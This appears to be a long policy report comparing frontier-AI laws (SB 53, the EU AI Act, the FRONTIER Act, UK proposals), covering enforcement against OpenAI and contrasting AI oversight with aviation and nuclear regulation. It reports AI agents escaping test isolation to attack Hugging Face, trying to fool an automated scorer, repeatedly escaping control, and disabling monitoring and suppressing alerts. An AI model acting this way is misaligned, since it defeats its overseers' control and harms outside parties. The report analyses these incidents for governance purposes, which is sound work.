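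Suppose California's SB 53 covers Alder, the invented company that postponed a release because its filter missed 4% of dangerous requests, above its own limit of 1%. Under the law, Alder could instead raise the limit to 5%. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and summarise its risk assessments by the time of release. If these disclosures were honest, it could release the model with the original filter. The public would know that Alder had weakened its rule, but SB 53 would give the state no power to reject the new limit.

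SB 53 makes some evasions harder. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, so Alder couldn't keep the 1% limit on its website while ignoring it. The law also explicitly covers internal use, so Alder couldn't limit its framework to public products. But the company can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, and it can propose its own "reasonable" schedule for reporting internal risks to the state.

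Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes a model belongs to this class if its training used more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer that signs the Code must write a framework with measurable risk tiers and go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

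In Europe, therefore, the law sets the duty and the framework describes how the company will meet it. If Alder raised its limit to 5% there, the Commission could find that a filter that lets this much through no longer mitigates the risk adequately, even if Alder followed its framework exactly. In California the framework largely determines the duty, which gives a company a reason to write a modest framework. Gallagher suspects Anthropic did this with its Frontier Compliance Framework.

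Under the EU AI Act, companies still make the first judgement about risk. They choose their risk tiers and usually their evaluators, and the Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk that the Commission could use to decide when to overrule them. Companies can also refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did in 2025, but they must then show by other means that they comply with the Act, which is less convenient.

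### What counts as an incident

The attack on Hugging Face shows how much depends on definitions. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
3. loss of control that causes death or injury
4. a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

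Nobody died or was injured in the attack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind could apply. The agents did try to fool what they thought was an automated scorer, and they escaped their isolation, but the law excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, but would still have to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The clearest loss of control so far might therefore not qualify, even though the law is about losing control of AI.

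The EU's Code of Practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but the AI Act doesn't cover research and testing before a model goes on the market. That exclusion may apply to the prototype that led the attack, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

California's deadline also starts on the day the company discovers an incident. Anthropic found its earliest break-in at least 84 days after it happened. If the incident qualified, a 15-day limit would allow a report as late as day 99, while a 48-hour limit would require one by day 86. Requiring companies to review old test runs regularly could have saved far more time than shortening the deadline.

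Reports under SB 53 go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting 1 January 2027. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it prevents outsiders from learning which developers have had the same accident more than once.

### The fight over a federal law

Congress has been arguing about whether a federal law should add to these state rules or replace them. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it would have let states regulate the use of AI but stopped them for three years from regulating how companies build it. In return, licensed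 auditors would have checked large developers every six months. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could preempt all three state laws on frontier developers.

The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills. They put its rules for catastrophic risk in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties, each of which includes the duties in the tier below.

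| Tier | Who falls into it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development | A published framework that meets federal minimum requirements; a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Continuous assessment by a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records |

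The FRONTIER Act measures spending as well as revenue, which closes a loophole in California's SB 53. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing isn't a "large" developer under SB 53, even if it trains one of the most powerful models in the world. The FRONTIER Act would count it as one once it had $50 million in revenue. The bill also defines critical safety incidents to include loss of control even when no one is killed or injured, so the attack on Hugging Face would fit the definition more easily.

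The verification organisation would judge whether a developer's safeguards achieve an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This cost-benefit test can produce a very different answer from the tolerance test. Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, well below the benefits, so the model passes. But a 1% chance is 100 times the tolerance of one in 10,000 that the public set in Alder's case. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a great deal of risk this way, and the forecasts about cures would probably come mainly from the developer itself.

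The FRONTIER Act would also fill the gap on stopping a dangerous model by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend its development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. These limits would protect companies from arbitrary shutdowns, but because the risk must be imminent, the power is unsuitable for a model that is merely too risky to release.

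As introduced, the bill would prevent states from adding their own duties on transparency, auditing, verification or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's office says the clause targets statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The list of duties doesn't include stop powers, so courts might have to decide whether a state could still create its own.

Trahan has since been reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would preempt only state laws that are less strict. It would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

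The new clause would change the federal rules from a maximum to a minimum for state laws. California could then require incident reports within 48 hours even if the federal rules allowed longer. But it will be hard to tell whether a state law is "less stringent" if it sets a shorter deadline and covers fewer companies.

Supporters of a federal ceiling on state AI rules want to spare developers a patchwork of laws. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, warned against "fifty different state laws". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, replied that state legislators have acted as a backstop while Congress stalled. Both have a point, but the three state laws are closely related, so they are not yet much of a patchwork. The record also supports Carson's argument, because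 only states have passed frontier laws.

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. An executive order can't repeal those laws, but it can put pressure on states. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, President Trump told the Commerce Department to withhold part of a $42.5 billion broadband programme from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June, that effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast.

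The current Congress ends in early January, and any bills it hasn't passed will expire. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a stricter bill in the House, but the Senate's rules usually require 60 votes. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if all members voted.

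### California's next step

California has begun to revise its own law. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from four experts, including Hadfield, who had proposed licensed private regulators years earlier. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline safety standards itself, which would address the main weakness of SB 53. Companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and the state could limit recursive self-improvement.

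CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a proposal to let officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Developers would have to show in advance that they can shut their models down. Other proposals would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Covering former employees matters because people often speak up only after they leave.

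The panel also suggests that the state could assign auditors to companies. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories to keep getting work. This problem would remain under the FRONTIER Act because developers would hire their own verification organisations, although a federal watchdog would report every year on how independent these organisations are. State assignment removes the developer's choice, but it only works if there are enough competent auditors.

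None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will decide whether to sign them. Two related laws already exist. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

### Britain's unanswered report

The British committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the proposed regulator could pause risky training, require independent verification and prohibit a release. It would be separate from UK AISI, which would supply technical evidence. Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable and answer to Parliament. Of all these proposals, the committee's is the clearest about who should set the risk tolerance, although it doesn't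 specify a level.

Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. MPs also heard that companies use different thresholds and each judges for itself whether it has met them, so two companies could make this promise in good faith and mean different things by "unsafe". UK AISI can't resolve the difference because companies give it access voluntarily.

Another parliamentary committee has criticised the law on liability. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) deals mainly with equality, privacy and people's right to a remedy, but it also concludes that British law gives powerful developers too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their models. Contracts that do this reduce $f$, the developer's share of the harm in the spending model, and so weaken its reason to spend on safety.

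The government normally has two months to reply to a committee, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* would be due in mid-January. It once agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised binding rules for the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. In April 2026, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan stressed instead that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Prime Minister Andy Burnham came closer to the committee's position on 30 November, when he asked for human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. But 10 Downing Street's account, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, mentions no bill on frontier AI. It does mention the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires serious attacks to be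 reported within 24 hours. That bill mainly covers essential services and their suppliers, which are more likely to be victims of rogue agents than to develop them.

Any British law would also have limited reach, since American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Burnham therefore wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit on 27–28 November 2027. UK AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting. The United States is the obvious obstacle, as Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) notes that the American testing centre gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of UK AISI's budget. The June draft in Congress would have raised that to $100 million, more than UK AISI receives. Even if the summit succeeded,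 governments would still have to put the agreed text into law.

### Legal speed and technical speed

The pace test is whether safeguards improve as fast as capabilities. For laws, we can at least compare dates. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports recent estimates that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every four months. The table shows how many doublings fit between a law's adoption and the date its duties take effect. For the EU, the starting point is the AI Act's entry into force on 1 August 2024.

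| Rule | Start | Waiting time | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 3 months | 0.75 | 1.7-fold |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 12 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 12 months | 3 | 8-fold |
| EU powers to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 24 months | 6 | 64-fold |
| EU high-risk duties, first group | 2 December 2027 | 40 months | 10 | about 1,000-fold |
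| EU high-risk duties, second group | 2 August 2028 | 48 months | 12 | about 4,100-fold |

The last two dates come from the EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It delayed the first group by 16 months, or four doublings. These duties concern uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, so the delay does not affect the rules for frontier models.

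Proposals can be slow too. According to the California Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53, yearly independent audits would not have started until 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. That start date was about 51 months, or nearly 13 doublings, after the governor signed the law. The final version dropped the audits. The three-year freeze on state laws in the June draft would have lasted nine doublings.

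These figures are rough, and the largest ones shouldn't be taken literally. If task length doubled every seven months, which is about METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, it would grow about 50-fold over the 40 months instead of 1,000-fold. Models have also become too capable for METR's tests, so nobody can confirm that the trend continues. The measure covers mostly software tasks, and danger doesn't rise in proportion to task length.

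A waiting period also weakens some rules more than others. A duty to assess whatever risks a model has can still make sense after ten doublings, but a fixed technical threshold may not. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that needs $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations today, twice California's threshold, would need only about $0.7 \times 10^{26}$ a year later, and the law would not cover a developer that trained only such models. SB 53 addresses this problem by requiring a state department to recommend new definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature still has to adopt them. The FRONTIER Act would let a federal official raise the thresholds by rule, but not lower them. Raising them would exempt smaller companies but wouldn't bring the more efficient model under the law.

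### Is transparency enough?

SB 53 was designed as a transparency law. Its opening findings state that leading developers already publish frameworks, but not all report consistently enough to protect the public. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, legislators wanted better evidence without burdening smaller companies, and supporters saw the law as a first step.

There is a good case for starting with disclosure. When legislators don't know which safeguards work, they can learn from what companies disclose, and a poor reporting rule is easier to correct than a poor technical standard. Disclosure also lets people compare companies, as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have done. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act. He likes that the bill leaves detailed standards out of the statute and would have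 licensed organisations assess whether a developer's framework is adequate. That outside assessment goes beyond transparency.

Critics object that disclosure doesn't stop companies from taking risks. Under SB 53, a company can report that its model is dangerous, explain why it considers the danger acceptable, and release the model the same day. Customers may stop buying from the company, but most of the potential victims aren't customers. Disclosure is therefore weakest where the spending model predicts the largest gap between what a company would spend and what society would spend.

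California's experience in 2026 strengthens this objection. SB 53 had been in force for half a year when OpenAI's staff saw agents probing the company's network and let the tests continue. The law required OpenAI to describe how it managed risks from internal use, but gave no outside body the power to inspect the test environment or stop the run. Inspectors might have missed the danger too, and the events of one summer can't show how many accidents the law prevented. Still, less than eleven months after the law took effect, the governor's panel responded by recommending outside testing and a power to shut models down.

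A government could keep the flexibility of the transparency approach and add a few of the missing powers. It could require independent tests of an agent's isolation, and order a pause when a test fails, without knowing the best way to isolate the agent. Deciding how much risk to accept is harder, and so far the EU, California and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have all avoided setting a numerical limit.

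## What enforcement has shown so far

Without a legal limit on risk, an authority that wants to act against a developer has to argue about the company's conduct, as California is now doing in court. On 16 November 2026, California became the first state to sue OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

### California's case against OpenAI

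Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit less than four months after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on Hugging Face. He alleges that the company endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled people about how carefully it ran the tests. The Los Angeles Times reported that his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

Much of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI's technical report, which describes the warnings its staff received in May and June. Bonta also points out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That history makes it hard for the company to claim that the danger surprised it.

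The complaint covers much more than Hugging Face. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure isn't comparable to the six runs in which Anthropic found break-ins, because "losing control" may include much milder events. It also can't be used to calculate a failure rate unless OpenAI says how many tests it ran.

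Another allegation may matter more for the future. OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such agents undermine OpenAI's main response to the July attack, which was to extend its monitoring.

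OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It points to its published reports, stronger safeguards and new framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. The company is right that the problem is common, since Anthropic and UK AISI had similar incidents. But the state's case is about how OpenAI handled the danger, and the warnings in May and June were specific to OpenAI. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

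The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told investigators. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*). OpenAI says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI could have given several briefings and still left detailed questions unanswered.

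Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, could produce a fuller account of what happened. That would fill an important gap, because the outside review by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded. But the public may learn little if the parties settle before trial. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

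### Why older law reaches further

The lawsuit makes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, a harm that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Neither International Business Times UK nor the Associated Press mentions SB 53 among the grounds. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because a practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

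There are good reasons to start with the older Unfair Competition Law. The attack may not fit SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, and the older law has no such definition or computing-power threshold. It also lets a judge order a company to change its practices, while SB 53 mainly provides for fines.

Criminal law is poorly suited to this kind of attack. The federal ban on hacking generally applies only when someone gains access intentionally. KQED pointed out that OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. A prosecutor would struggle to show that any person intended the attack.

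The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised, because a business can create a nuisance without having said anything about safety. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could reply that tests of hacking ability are a safety measure, since a developer can't apply a capability threshold without measuring the capability. That would be a good defence of testing in general, but a much weaker one for resuming the tests two days after staff learned that agents had taken control of an internal service.

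Governments can also use general laws to enforce newer ones. LawAI, a research institute, notes that California's AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data, has no enforcement provision. The Attorney General would probably have to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

However, broad law gives companies little guidance in advance. A judge may decide in 2028 that a test in 2026 was unreasonably dangerous, but a safety team planning a test next week needs to know how many layers of isolation the test must have. Other laboratories could learn from a detailed order against OpenAI, but it wouldn't bind them.

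The state wants a court order, civil penalties, and the return of money or profits that OpenAI gained through the alleged misconduct. The penalties are up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court found one violation for each of 80 incidents and held both named defendants liable, the total would be

$$80 \times 2 \times \$2{,}500 = \$400{,}000$$

The total would be very different if the judge counted the people OpenAI had misled. One million Californians would bring it to $2.5 billion for a single defendant. Recovering profits is also uncertain, because OpenAI never sold the research prototype that led the attack. The state would have to connect the alleged misconduct to products that customers did buy.

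The court order could therefore be the most valuable part of a victory, because OpenAI can currently abandon the safeguards it added after the attack at any time. If a judge ordered it to keep them, it would have to ask the court before changing them.

### Suits over harm to users

States began suing OpenAI over its chatbot months before they sued over its agents. Florida filed the first such lawsuit on 1 June 2026, according to its Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Florida alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. PPC Land (2026) reports ten claims, including negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

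In its complaint, Florida also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Personal liability could affect an executive's decisions even when a fine would be trivial for the company, but it is harder to establish because the state has to connect Altman's own conduct to the harm.

OpenAI responded that it had built protections for minors into ChatGPT, including age prediction and parental tools, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Florida considers these safeguards inadequate. Less than two weeks after Florida sued, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects such as children, health data and the chatbot's tendency to flatter users, according to Lyn (2026), *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. Eight states, both Republican and Democratic, filed further suits in October.

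Private plaintiffs are suing too. In the lawsuit Adam Raine's family brought against OpenAI over his death, the *First Amended Complaint* combines a claim under the Unfair Competition Law with claims of negligence and strict product liability. Under strict liability, the family must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless.

OpenAI also faces 38 suits in a US federal court over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. CIVICUS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), an interview with the Harvard research fellow Caio Machado, reports that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's account months earlier, and that its staff had reviewed and banned it without telling the police. The plaintiffs allege that some employees wanted to alert the police and that their leaders overruled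 them. OpenAI says the activity didn't meet its threshold for referral to the police at the time, but would under its revised criteria.

The case resembles the disputes over safety frameworks, because OpenAI set the threshold, applied it and later changed it. However, Machado warns that a broad legal duty to report could lead companies to refer people who are writing fiction or describing a fear. He wants a clear standard, human review and a way for people to challenge mistakes.

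Courts have already helped uncover information. British Columbia obtained the attacker's chat logs only through a lawsuit, after OpenAI refused to share them. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it will choose what to disclose.

These cases are easier to bring than a case about a narrowly avoided catastrophe because they have identifiable victims and often a written record of what the chatbot told them. OpenAI can therefore expect to pay for a larger share of this harm, so it has a stronger financial reason to prevent it.

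### Federal and European action

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating the whole AI industry. On 30 September, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that an official had confirmed the inquiry. Myrow describes it as following the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. If Axios is right, the inquiry wasn't originally a response to OpenAI's announcement, though it may since have expanded to cover the attack.

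Myrow warns that such investigations can take years. The FTC also has limited power over first violations of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. It usually obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company later breaks it.

Fifteen states besides California haven't waited for the federal government and have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena on 24 August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026). These overlapping inquiries may duplicate work, but they also make it harder for one settlement or change in political priorities to end the scrutiny.

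The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and evaluate a model. Before it imposes a fine, it has to give the company its preliminary findings and a chance to respond. It can take the early steps without announcing them, so a lack of public action in the first four months wouldn't show whether the Commission was inactive or still collecting evidence.

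### What a penalty is worth

The value of a fine as a deterrent depends on its size and on how likely the company is to pay it. Suppose a company gains $G$ by breaking a rule, the fine is $F$, and the chance that an authority discovers the violation and makes the fine stick is $q$. Counting only the fine, the violation pays whenever

$$G > qF$$

SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The table applies both maximums to a company with $20 billion in annual revenue and shows how long the company would take to earn the expected fine.

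| Chance of paying | SB 53, one violation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million (26 minutes) | $600 million (11 days) |
| 25% | $250,000 (7 minutes) | $150 million (2.7 days) |
| 5% | $50,000 (79 seconds) | $30 million (13 hours) |

A fixed cap also becomes a weaker penalty as a company grows. With revenue of $60 billion a year, the company would earn $1 million in about nine minutes, while the European maximum would triple to $1.8 billion.

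Suppose Alder, the invented company for which each week of delay costs $500 million, has revenue of $20 billion and its framework requires one more week of testing. If it skips the week and California is certain to fine it $1 million, it still comes out $499 million ahead. The maximum European fine would deter it only if the chance of paying it were above 83%. If the chance were 25%, the fine would have to be $2 billion, or 10% of its revenue.

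Real companies don't decide on this basis alone. A violation can drive away customers and employees and lead to lawsuits, and a court may find several violations in one episode. Authorities can also impose restrictions that cost a company far more than a fine. If Alder earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, withdrawing its models there for three months would cost it $1 billion. If a California judge halted its work for two weeks, it would lose the same amount, 1,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation.

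Fines can also discourage companies from reporting their accidents. Suppose an incident reveals that Alder broke its own framework, and an authority has only a 10% chance of discovering this without Alder's help. If Alder reports the incident and pays the maximum fine under SB 53, it loses $1 million. If it hides the incident, it risks a second $1 million fine for failing to report, but its expected penalty is only 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. For reporting to cost Alder less than hiding, the fines for a concealed violation would have to total more than $10 million, or the fine for companies that come forward would have to be much lower.

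California's lawsuit uses OpenAI's own count of more than 80 incidents against the company, which may lead other laboratories to count less carefully. But if the state ignored the count, a company could avoid responsibility for any failure by publishing a report about it. Reuters notes that AI companies have often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Outside detection therefore catches violations and also gives companies more reason to disclose voluntarily.

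### Who can investigate

*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bonta's office announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". A few specialists can make a large difference to a team of lawyers, but the amount of evidence is daunting. Anthropic, for example, searched 141,006 test runs for break-ins. At 15 minutes per run, one person working 1,750 hours a year would need about 20 years to read them all.

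Investigators will have to use AI for most of this reading, as Wijk and colleagues did. A regulator could avoid using a model from the company under investigation, but it would still depend on the industry for its tools.

The public bodies with technical expertise have less legal power than their work might suggest. CAISI, the American testing centre, and the UK AISI depend on companies' consent for access to unreleased models, and neither can fine a developer. CAISI also has less funding than the UK AISI, and a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns CAISI's yearly budget in under four and a half hours. The EU's AI Office can draw on the Commission's power to demand access, but that power helps only if the Office's staff know what to ask for and can test what they receive.

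Private groups can't easily make up for a slow authority. In February 2026, The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026). Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. The group can publish its evidence and file a complaint, but if the Attorney General decides not to act, no court will rule on whether OpenAI broke the law.

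### How to read a short record

A small number of cases could mean that companies are obeying the law, that the law permits most of the conduct that worries people, or that authorities haven't had time to act. More cases wouldn't necessarily mean that companies are behaving worse, because a regulator with better investigators would find more violations.

Time is the main problem in Europe. If an authority needs ten months to bring a public case after a violation, even a violation on the first day of the Commission's new powers wouldn't lead to one until June 2027. California sued faster, but OpenAI had already admitted its role and published a detailed report. An authority that had to discover the facts itself would probably need longer.

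California's first yearly summary of incident reports under SB 53 should make it easier to tell whether the law is too narrow. OpenAI alone has admitted more than 80 losses of control, so if the summary contains only a handful of incidents from the whole industry, either SB 53's definition excludes most of these events or companies aren't reporting them.

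## Comparison with other industries, and the cost of stricter rules

People who judge AI by the standards of other industries often have civil aviation and nuclear power in mind. Regulators in both industries collect reports of many failures that hurt nobody. They have also put numbers on acceptable risk, which legislators have so far avoided doing for AI.

### Who decides in aviation and nuclear power

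In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates reactors.

| | Civil aviation | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable risk | FAA | NRC | Each developer |
| Who verifies it | The manufacturer analyses the design; the FAA decides whether to certify it | The owner analyses the plant; the NRC licenses and inspects it | The developer, sometimes with evaluators it invites |
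| Who can stop operation | FAA | NRC | The developer, or a court after a lawsuit |
| How near misses are reported | Confidentially to NASA, besides mandatory reports | To the NRC, often within hours | To state offices, under narrow definitions |

The FAA's target for aircraft systems is that any failure likely to kill several people should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, allows less serious failures to be more frequent. It also explains where the number came from. When British regulators certified Concorde, they started from about one severe accident per million flight hours and guessed that faults in the design of aircraft systems caused 10% of such accidents. To avoid having to add up every hazard, they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures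 and gave each an equal share:

$$10^{-6} \times 10\% \div 100 = 10^{-9}$$

The number began as a rough guess, and the FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The FAA warns that the number is not a goal for the accident rate and that meeting it on paper doesn't prove a design is safe. A separate rule requires that no single failure, however unlikely, can cause a catastrophe.

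The NRC's 1986 policy is that a normally operating plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' risk of dying of cancer, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Reactor Risk*. For accidents, NRC (1997) gives an objective of at most one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The United States has about 95 reactors, so this would allow roughly one such accident a century. Core damage does not necessarily kill anyone, because further barriers surround the core.

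The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can both stop a company from operating. The FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, but only after two crashes had killed 346 people and most other countries had grounded the plane. The NRC acted before an accident at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where it ordered a shutdown in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Critics of AI governance want a regulator that would similarly act on bad practice before it causes an accident.

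Near misses provide much of the evidence for such decisions. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which can't punish them, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. This reduces their incentive to hide incidents. Alder, the invented AI company, would have such an incentive under SB 53. The NRC grades equipment problems and near misses from green to red, by how much each one is estimated to have raised the risk of core damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, notes that only one of these events led to core damage in four decades. Regulators could therefore learn from many events that did not damage a core.

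In both aviation and nuclear power, companies do some of the verification work but can't approve their own results. Boeing employees did part of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, and Congress tightened the law in 2020. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) objected that the NRC required plant owners to calculate their own accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the work. The NRC now has a guide for judging whether such calculations are technically adequate.

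### Does any AI developer state a comparable number?

None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored stated how high a probability of catastrophe the company would accept, and OpenAI hadn't explicitly linked its capability thresholds to its definition of severe harm.

xAI came closer to using numbers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), its framework at the time required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But this is a test score, like xAI's limit on lying, and a model could meet it and still create a large risk if many people wanted to misuse it. In its summer 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute was still urging Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes a similar criticism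 of the phrase "meaningful uplift", which identifies the right worry about biological weapons but is too vague to enforce consistently.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes how a developer could connect the two kinds of number. Once a company has set its risk tolerance and the level of capability it is planning for, it can work out how good its safeguards must be. In the Alder example, the tolerance is one attack in 10,000 years, 20 would-be attackers each send 100 requests, and one attack occurs for every 1,000 people who get help. Each attacker's chance of getting help must therefore stay below 0.5%, which means the filter may miss only about one dangerous request in 20,000, but it misses one in 125.

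The arithmetic is easy, but Alder's inputs are invented. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to find real ones. They define expected harm as the number of attacks a year multiplied by the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. For cybercrime, they started from an estimate of current damage but had to use illustrative values for how much AI adds. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to justify any number.

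### How far the comparison holds

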